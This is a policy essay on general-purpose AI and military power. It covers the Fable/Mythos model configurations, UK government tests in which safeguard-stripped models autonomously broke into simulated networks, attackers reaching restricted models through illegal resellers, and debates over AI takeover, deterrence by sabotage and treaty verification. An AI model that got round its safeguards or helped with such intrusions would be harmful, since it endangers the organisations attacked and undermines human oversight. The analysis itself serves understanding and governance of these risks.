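In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, describes Fable and Mythos as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or weaken its help in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and customers have to apply for it.

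According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. In most applications, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Security teams and life scientists can ask Anthropic to verify them and give them more help.

The same page shows that the two products are alike in other respects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Of the two, Anthropic gives hacking scores only for Mythos, which found 89.6 percent of the flaws in a test based on known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from two months earlier, in September, had scored 78.3 percent. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday coding and office work, beat that earlier score with 81.3 percent when its safeguards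 were off.

A Holt tractor and a Mark I tank both ran on tracks, but the army had to add armour and guns to turn a tractor into a tank, so anyone could tell the two apart. Britain needed 23 months to get from Swinton's proposal to a tank in battle. An inspector who compared the model weights of Fable and Mythos would find no comparable addition, because Anthropic only has to leave out restrictions on what its model can already do.

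When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it worked with the US government to give the model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who wanted to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Attackers look for the same flaws, so whether Mythos serves as a weapon depends on who uses it, not on its having fewer restrictions.

American computer exporters in the 1990s also did not always know who their buyers were. Anthropic has an advantage over them because its customers use the model through a service. Anthropic keeps their questions and the model's answers for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor use this way, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

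Even with this information, it is hard to separate harmful from harmless use. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch innocent requests and trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. If they triggered in exactly 5 percent, and one session in 10,000 were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be innocent. This helps explain why Anthropic sends a flagged question to a weaker model instead of banning the customer.

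Companies can also quickly change their minds about who should have access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered its first Mythos model too dangerous to release widely with any existing safeguards, and limited it to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

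### Government tests of hacking skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. Its older networks were small and had no defenders. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview broke into one of them, called The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, and into the harder Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

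In December 2026 the institute reported results from a much harder network, Zero Energy. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive research, with separate sections for office work, network management and research. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find. Each model started with a computer on the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research section without human help.

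| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Both successful models are general-purpose language models that OpenAI also sells for office work and programming. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models tested ideas about the network, combined what they learned from different parts of it,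 and wrote or repaired tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

Twelve successes are strong evidence that the model can do this task, but they don't prove that it always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of solving all twelve.

AISI also lists ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than the designers intended. Unlike the test network, real companies also have cloud services, old equipment and employees who make mistakes, which could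 help or hinder an attacker.

Zorz adds that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that it thought better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The test therefore doesn't establish the upper limit of what the models can do, or estimate how often they would succeed against a well-staffed bank.

Earlier measurements also show rapid improvement. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos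 Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

Models that anyone can download lagged the leading models in hacking skill by six to ten months in 2025, according to AISI. AISI found a smaller gap in later tests but warns that this may not hold for the large advances since February 2026. If a lag of six to ten months applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, a downloadable model could match it between about May and September 2027. No company could then monitor how people used that model or withdraw access to it.

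### What attackers did with AI in the autumn of 2026

AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported on 24 November that such attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining agent software that security testers had developed to check their clients' defences with cheap downloadable models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, which was reportedly also used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

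These tools were built for defenders, and attackers could use them without rebuilding them. Compared with people without such tools, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. But the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency expected that later tools might be stealthier.

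This is consistent with the results from Zero Energy. AISI removed the safeguards from the strongest available models and tested them on a hardened network. Many real attackers had weaker models but found plenty of badly defended organisations, so they had little reason to invent anything. Safeguards on the strongest commercial models may also have kept some attackers from using them, though the illegal resellers show that people can get around such controls.

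The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said on 3 November that the risk was growing because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Defenders were also finding more weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

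The agency nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, thinks automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Organisations also have to test and install a fix on every affected machine, and an intruder may need only one machine they missed. After the Zero Energy results, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advises all organisations to reconsider their risks.

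A capability that is "faster but not novel" can still matter a great deal militarily. The lorries at Verdun were ordinary, and the French army's achievement was to keep enough of them moving. A government with thousands of cheap agents could attack more organisations at once than its human specialists could, even if each attack used a familiar weakness. But the NCSC's evidence is about incidents in general, so it cannot show how much any armed force has gained.

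### The weaknesses in cryptography

General models have also found weaknesses that human experts had missed in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed, and the companies described them as no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

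The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods. They restricted access to the findings and said they would strengthen safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks of this kind. Both companies also moved their own switch to the newer standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

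According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a statement on 2 December that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Both could be correct, because the NSA protects secrets that have to last for decades, and an opponent can record encrypted messages now and read them later. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing which algorithms are affected.

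Anthropic's earlier work shows the effort involved more clearly. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reports that in 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which endangered systems in use. One was in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The Decoder reports that one run cost about $100,000, and that people who were not cryptography experts spent several hundred hours checking the results. That much money and time is well within reach of a university department, and even more so of an intelligence agency.

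The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s. In December 2026 the sensitive item was knowledge of how to defeat encryption, and two companies had it before the government did. A rival could not have discovered their work by watching their computers, because research in pure mathematics would have looked much the same. Anyone who obtained the findings would still need working software and access to the encrypted data, but an intelligence agency that already intercepts messages would need very little else.

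The two companies argue that testing models in this way gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop opponents from making similar discoveries. Governments may also find this persuasive because a state that stopped its own companies from doing this research would have to trust, without being able to check, that laboratories elsewhere had stopped too.

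### What armed forces have to add

States began trying out general models for military work soon after ChatGPT appeared. By 2024, according to Hickey, they had experimented with using them for intelligence analysis, target recognition, planning, command and control, disinformation and support for cyber operations. For battlefield assessment and planning, military users were testing Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, which connect language models to an organisation's own data. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though its relationship with Anthropic later broke down over the terms of use.

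Most of these jobs resemble office work, so armed forces can start with nearly the same product that civilian customers use. They still need secure computers, up-to-date intelligence, and officers who know when the answers are unreliable.

In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a prototype called ChatBIT. They took an early version of Llama, a language model that Meta lets people download, and trained it further to answer military questions. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for a language model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. The published work does not show that any Chinese unit relied on ChatBIT, or that it was much better than an ordinary chatbot.

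Fielding an armed drone requires an aircraft, a camera, explosives, and crews trained to work with infantry and artillery, as well as a model. The model that recognises vehicles in the drone's video is usually small and specialised, because a large one would need too much power and computing equipment to fit on board. A general model can help engineers write the recognition software or help staff officers plan missions, so it contributes indirectly, as a machine tool does.

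This division may not last. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), observes that general systems are taking over specialised functions. Anthropic's results point the same way. On a test with simulated robots, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 about ten weeks earlier. Simulated robots do not face mud, jammed radio signals or enemy fire, so armed forces would still need long trials.

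Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials, many of whom thought adoption would matter more than the technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared the armed forces to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. These views support Scharre's estimate that the American military is years behind the leading AI companies.

The paper also describes how general models could have large military effects without controlling a weapon. Suppose that from 2030 AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 navies would have made a century's worth of progress, and might be able to find the missile submarines that the United States and some other nuclear powers count on to survive an attack. Jervis thought these submarines made both superpowers safer because nobody could find them. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and sea trials and sensor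 manufacturing would not speed up as much as calculations. But a rival would struggle to respond in time, since navies keep submarines for decades.

### Biological weapons and scarce skills

Anthropic's safeguards cover biology because the company thinks Fable 5.2 could help someone build biological weapons. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, compared with 79.1 percent for the September version. Biologists use such proteins to develop medicines. The score measures design skill, not whether the model could guide an unskilled person through laboratory work.

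People with money and education have failed at that work. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and tried to make biological weapons, but none of its attempts is known to have hurt anyone. The Soviet Union succeeded with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. These cases suggest that practical skill and organisation were harder to obtain than published knowledge.

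A model that could replace some of this skill would therefore remove a more important obstacle in biology than in nuclear work. Inspectors also have less to count in biology, because no biological material plays quite the same role as enriched uranium. Anthropic can limit the help its own customers receive, but treaty inspectors would still struggle to tell a drug company from a weapons laboratory, because the two use similar equipment.

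### Hiding and finding nuclear programmes

Knowledge is a smaller part of building a nuclear weapon. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants for making fissile material, and very little to designing the bombs. A model can give engineering advice, but it cannot supply uranium or build a plant unnoticed.

Allison and Herzog still think that AI could make secret programmes easier. Much of the skill in nuclear engineering comes from experience that nobody has fully written down, and language models may replace some of that experience. Companies train these models for general scientific ability because customers will pay for it, so the models' relevant knowledge improves even though no company is trying to help a weapons programme. The last stages of weapon-making can take place in small laboratories that are hard to find. Expert advice could therefore matter more to a state that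 already has fissile material than to one that has none.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical, arguing that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes because their institutions were weak and the work was complicated. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers helped start the army's drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the hobbyists already had drones, while people skilled in using AI would still need to obtain plutonium.

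Allison and Herzog describe the contest between hiding and detection with an index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme at time t, and D is others' ability to detect it. A positive value means that hiding is more likely to succeed. They start with P at 20 and D at 50 because they think detection has a clear lead today. They assume that P improves smoothly along an S-shaped curve, driven by commercial technology, while D improves in sudden steps, usually after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained new powers in 1997 only after Iraq's secret programme came to light.

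The timing of these steps can matter a great deal. In an invented example, P rises towards a ceiling of 100 according to

P(t) = 100 / (1 + 4e^(−0.35t))

with t in years. P overtakes D just before the end of the fourth year. If governments then raise D from 50 to 60 at the end of the fifth, detection regains the lead for only about six weeks.

P's ceiling matters more than the speed of AI progress, because if the ceiling were 45 instead of 100, P would never reach 50, however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog include a scenario in which progress levels off like this, and the need for fissile material is the strongest reason to expect it. The index's units do not correspond to anything measurable, so it cannot show which scenario is more realistic.

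AI already helps with detection. The organisation preparing to enforce a worldwide nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining data on ground vibrations, sound waves in air and water, and radioactive traces. Governments left underground tests out of their 1963 treaty because they were hard to tell from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies use similar methods to look for suspicious purchases in trade and financial records, and the IAEA is using AI to improve remote monitoring.

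Inspectors also need permission to use such tools. Allison and Herzog point out that promising methods can go unused for years while governments argue over sovereignty and commercial secrets. Better software could have alerted the IAEA sooner to the traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan, but it could not have measured the uranium inside them.

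## The dispute over treating AI as a weapon, 2025 to 2026

Armed forces use general models mostly for tasks that resemble office work, and for a time American defence agencies bought Anthropic's Claude for such tasks with little controversy. In early 2026 the company and the government fell out over two military uses. The dispute soon led commentators to argue about whether a state should treat a general model as a weapon.

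### Anthropic and the Department of War

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, could use Anthropic's model Claude for foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could not enforce these limits through the software or directly see how the department used the model.

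In autumn 2025 the US defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

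After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set the designation aside. The government's appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still ongoing in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department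 of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

The judges in Washington relied partly on traits that all large language models share. At the hearing in May, one judge called Claude unpredictable and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than competitors' models.

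The majority's written reasoning was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover anyone who could alter a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use old versions for ever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

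Thayer (2026), who supports the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face serious uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses. An army would have the same worry about a supplier of engines or ammunition, so the argument does not depend on AI being a weapon. The worry is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do.

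### Thompson's nuclear argument and Amodei's comparisons

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took the argument much further in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He started from Amodei's comment in January that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which the United States was then allowing, was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Thompson asked what would follow from taking the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do to the countries that have them, which is why it could bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes as important, a company that decides how its models are used is building a power that could rival the American military, and no state will tolerate that. Thompson concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position, it should expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

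This argument concerns a general capability that does not yet exist. Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the American military, but the contract concerned two particular uses of a current model. A forecast about future AI might justify preparing to control it, but it does not show that a company selling today's models must accept every term the government wants.

He also endorses an argument that applies better to the present. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or company executives should regulate the military, and pointed out that "autonomous" and "defensive" are hard to define. Someone has to interpret these words during an operation, and there is a strong case that it should be an official who answers to voters. This argument holds for particular weapons whether or not AI is like a nuclear bomb.

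Amodei's remark was about chips, which are enablers and two steps away from any weapon. He has compared the models themselves with something else. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that the best analogy for now is to cars, aeroplanes or drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers:

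- help with cyber attacks,
- help with biological weapons,
- loss of human control,
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block a model that failed. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules. Even this compares AI to a material that someone still has to make into a bomb.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had to defend the nuclear comparison when the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, asked him why private companies should build something comparable to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide which of its products people may have. He said Anthropic had worked with the American nuclear security agency to test its models'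 knowledge of nuclear technology. On this view, the nuclear comparison applies to some of the factory's products. But the company would still own the factory, which was Ben Thompson's concern.

### Patel's industrial revolution

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation. By Thompson's logic, he argues, a nineteenth-century government could have seized any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused its terms. Industrialisation also produced bombers, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear weapons, and free societies responded by restricting those products. Patel would likewise ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyber attacks, and pass laws against its abuse by governments.

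Patel is not neutral, since he joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But he says that as defence secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too, because an army can't let a supplier switch off technology it depends on. He objects to punishing the company. The department could sign with one of half a dozen competitors, so he thinks it had little reason to override one company's property rights.

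The history of engines supports much of this, since governments limited tanks but not tractors. But states also took some control over industry. The German lorry subsidies before 1914 let the army claim the vehicles in wartime, and the 1950 law that Hegseth threatened to use was meant to keep American steel and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Nuclear technology fits Patel's account even less well, because inspectors check enrichment plants as well as bombs. If governments had banned only the finished weapon, a country could have prepared almost everything else without inspection.

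A ban on harmful uses works best when turning the general capability into a weapon takes a long time or is easy to see. An attacker has to add very little to a general AI model to use it in a cyber attack. Launching a cyber attack is already a crime in most countries, yet AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026.

Patel's own example of surveillance also shows how a general capability can make a particular use practical. He assumes 100 million cameras in the United States and a model that looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process data, at a price of 10 cents per million. The yearly cost is

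10⁸ cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 / 10⁶ ≈ $32 billion

If prices fall tenfold each year, as Patel expects, the cost will drop to about $32 million after three years. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the video and acting on it, but a government might soon be able to afford surveillance that was never outlawed because nobody had enough staff to do it. Patel adds that if the leading companies refused to help, the government could use a freely downloadable model a year or so later. A company's contract terms can therefore delay such a use but not prevent it.

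Patel disagrees with Amodei about regulators. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a government could use them to punish models that criticise it or refuse its orders. Amodei would let regulators block models only over the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Patel expects officials to stretch any such power, and cites the supply chain law as an example. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that he does not know how to design it safely.

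### Smith's question about unregulated weapons

In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith agrees with Thompson that a state needs a monopoly on force. An American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. Smith writes that if a company came to control an intelligence more powerful than every government, the company's head would in effect rule the world. Smith's argument, like Thompson's, depends on a future general capability.

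His other argument is about AI agents that already exist. He thinks an angry teenager might soon be able to get an agent to arrange a biological attack, and asks why anyone is allowed to use one without a licence. His answer is that no agent had yet caused a disaster, much as few people thought of airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001.

The biological example assumes that an agent could obtain skilled laboratory work as easily as it writes code. Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists failed at this work. If a laboratory accepted the agent's order, someone there could also stop the attack. Smith's question is harder to answer for cyber attacks, because the agent needs only a computer.

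Smith gives the best reason against treating agents like guns. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, but banning cars would wreck the economy. States instead license drivers, set safety standards and punish dangerous driving, without having to decide whether a car is a weapon. Smith's concern therefore leads to something quite close to Amodei's proposal.

### Could the general capability itself be the prize?

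Thompson and Smith both rely on the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI system might design weapons, write their software and help to build its own successor. The comparison with engines leaves this out, because an engine can do none of these things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. If AI could bring such a lead by itself, governments would have reason to race for the general capability, and the fact that AI is not a weapon would offer little reassurance.

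In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how such a system might surpass the most capable people in skill, work on tasks for days or weeks, order materials and direct experiments. In earlier cases, people had to carry out each costly step in turning a general capability into a deployed force. This system could carry out many of those steps itself, so the conversion would take less time.

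The size of the advantage depends on how fast AI improves as well as on how far ahead the leader is. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is m months ahead, the leader has

2^(m/d)

times as much. With a lead of six months, that is about 1.4 times if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Nobody has a single unit for capability, so this only illustrates why people who expect AI to speed up its own development worry about leads that would otherwise be trivial.

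*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, describes several ways such a lead could matter. It could produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind, or shift power more broadly through the economy and armed forces. The paper also considers weapons made by people without expert knowledge, systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself. Governments could at least name a wonder weapon in a treaty, since it would be a particular application, but a shift of power through the economy would come from the general capability, as it did with electricity, and negotiators would have no single object to limit.

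Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that capability turns into power so easily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields, as it did with electricity. Armed forces would also need factories, trials and trained crews. Even if a model could design a new submarine in an afternoon, a shipyard would still need years to build it.

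Leads in AI have also been short. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field. A country with nuclear missiles could resist a rival that had better AI, unless the AI also let the rival find and destroy those missiles.

These replies are convincing for weapons that need new factories, but weaker for cyber attacks and research, where a model performs much of the task and less has to be built. No event by late 2026 had shown that a lead in AI gave any state a decisive advantage, but the slow spread of electricity does not rule one out. Even without such evidence, governments may act because they fear a rival will gain that advantage.

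### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from that fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and expect rivals to sabotage any state that seems about to get it first. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying, move to covert damage and cyber attacks, and finally bomb data centres.

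The proposal also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. Governments would track chips much as they track fissile material. Another part covers competition, including more chip factories in the United States.

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that a rival's project will succeed, and that sabotage would stop it with probability p. If success would cost the government D and sabotage would cost it C, including retaliation, then attacking is worthwhile when

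q × p × D > C

If, to use invented numbers, D is 100 times C and sabotage works half the time, the government should attack once q is above 2 percent. The difficulty is that the worse a government expects the rival's success to be, the less evidence it needs before it attacks, and an ordinary commercial data centre could be enough.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between deterrence by sabotage and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice. Deterrence by sabotage requires a government to act when its rival has only done research. The government must also believe that the sabotage will work, although the rival can spread its computers over many sites. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability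 Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that outsiders may miss a breakthrough or see one where there is none.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states do not need perfect knowledge to deter each other. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help. That threshold is more definite than "superintelligence", but the automation of research is a matter of degree, and every leading company has a commercial reason to increase it.

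Sabotage can make dangerous material harder to track. After the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants, inspectors lost track of the country's highly enriched uranium. Model weights would be even easier to hide than uranium. Bombing a data centre could slow the next training run, but it could not remove a model its owner had already copied elsewhere.

### Objections to the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to any borrowing of nuclear rules, because nuclear weapons have one purpose and need a scarce material, while AI has thousands of uses and private companies spread it. They would regulate AI sector by sector, as governments already do with medicine and aviation. Their approach follows from Horowitz's earlier comparison of AI with engines. It works well when one agency oversees a given use,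 but it is less clear who would oversee a general model that can do dangerous things in several sectors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject nonproliferation. They argue that limiting who may have powerful models concentrates power in a few companies and becomes harder to enforce as models get cheaper. A model has no way to distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would put more defences, such as email filters, where the harm occurs. This approach, which they call resilience, has a good record in computer security, although Britain's cyber agency expects attackers to gain more than defenders from AI in the short term.

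Michael Vermeer of RAND compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents for governing AI in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Governments found physical goods such as uranium easier to control than things people could copy, such as encryption code. AI involves both, so the nuclear comparison fits chips better than it fits published models.

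Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control a category error, because arms control limits arms and AI is a general capability. This objection holds for a treaty on AI as a whole, but not for a ban on one type of autonomous weapon, which is clearly an arm. Controls can also cover things that are not weapons, such as enrichment plants, which are subject to inspection. And if Dodge and Hochberg are right about how much power AI could give a state, that state's rivals have more reason to want limits on AI, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

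### Monitoring large training runs

Most proposals for verifying such limits concentrate on training, because it takes so much computing power. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. An H200 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Training the model would then keep 30,000 chips busy for a little over three months and use roughly 40 megawatts of electricity.

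A limit on the size of training runs, like the ban on national enrichment plants that Lilienthal's board proposed, would remove the need to decide whether a project was military or civilian. But it would stop medical research as well as weapons work if both needed training runs above the limit.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors might check compliance with such a limit. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the record. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a secret data centre.

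The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction f of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of n chips misses all of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a country's chips took part, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about, just as nuclear safeguards work only for known material. Chips have been smuggled and rented in recent years, which suggests that a complete register would be hard to compile, especially for chips already sold.

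Any threshold would also go out of date, but unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, it would have to fall over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 30,000 chips would take 3,750 after two years and fewer than 500 after four, even if the chips did not improve. Developers also improve models after the main training run and give them more computing power when they answer questions, and a limit on training alone would miss these improvements.

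Mauricio Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that checking large AI projects could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments prepared well in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a longer study by Baker and colleagues, several of them at RAND, describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor them, and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment.

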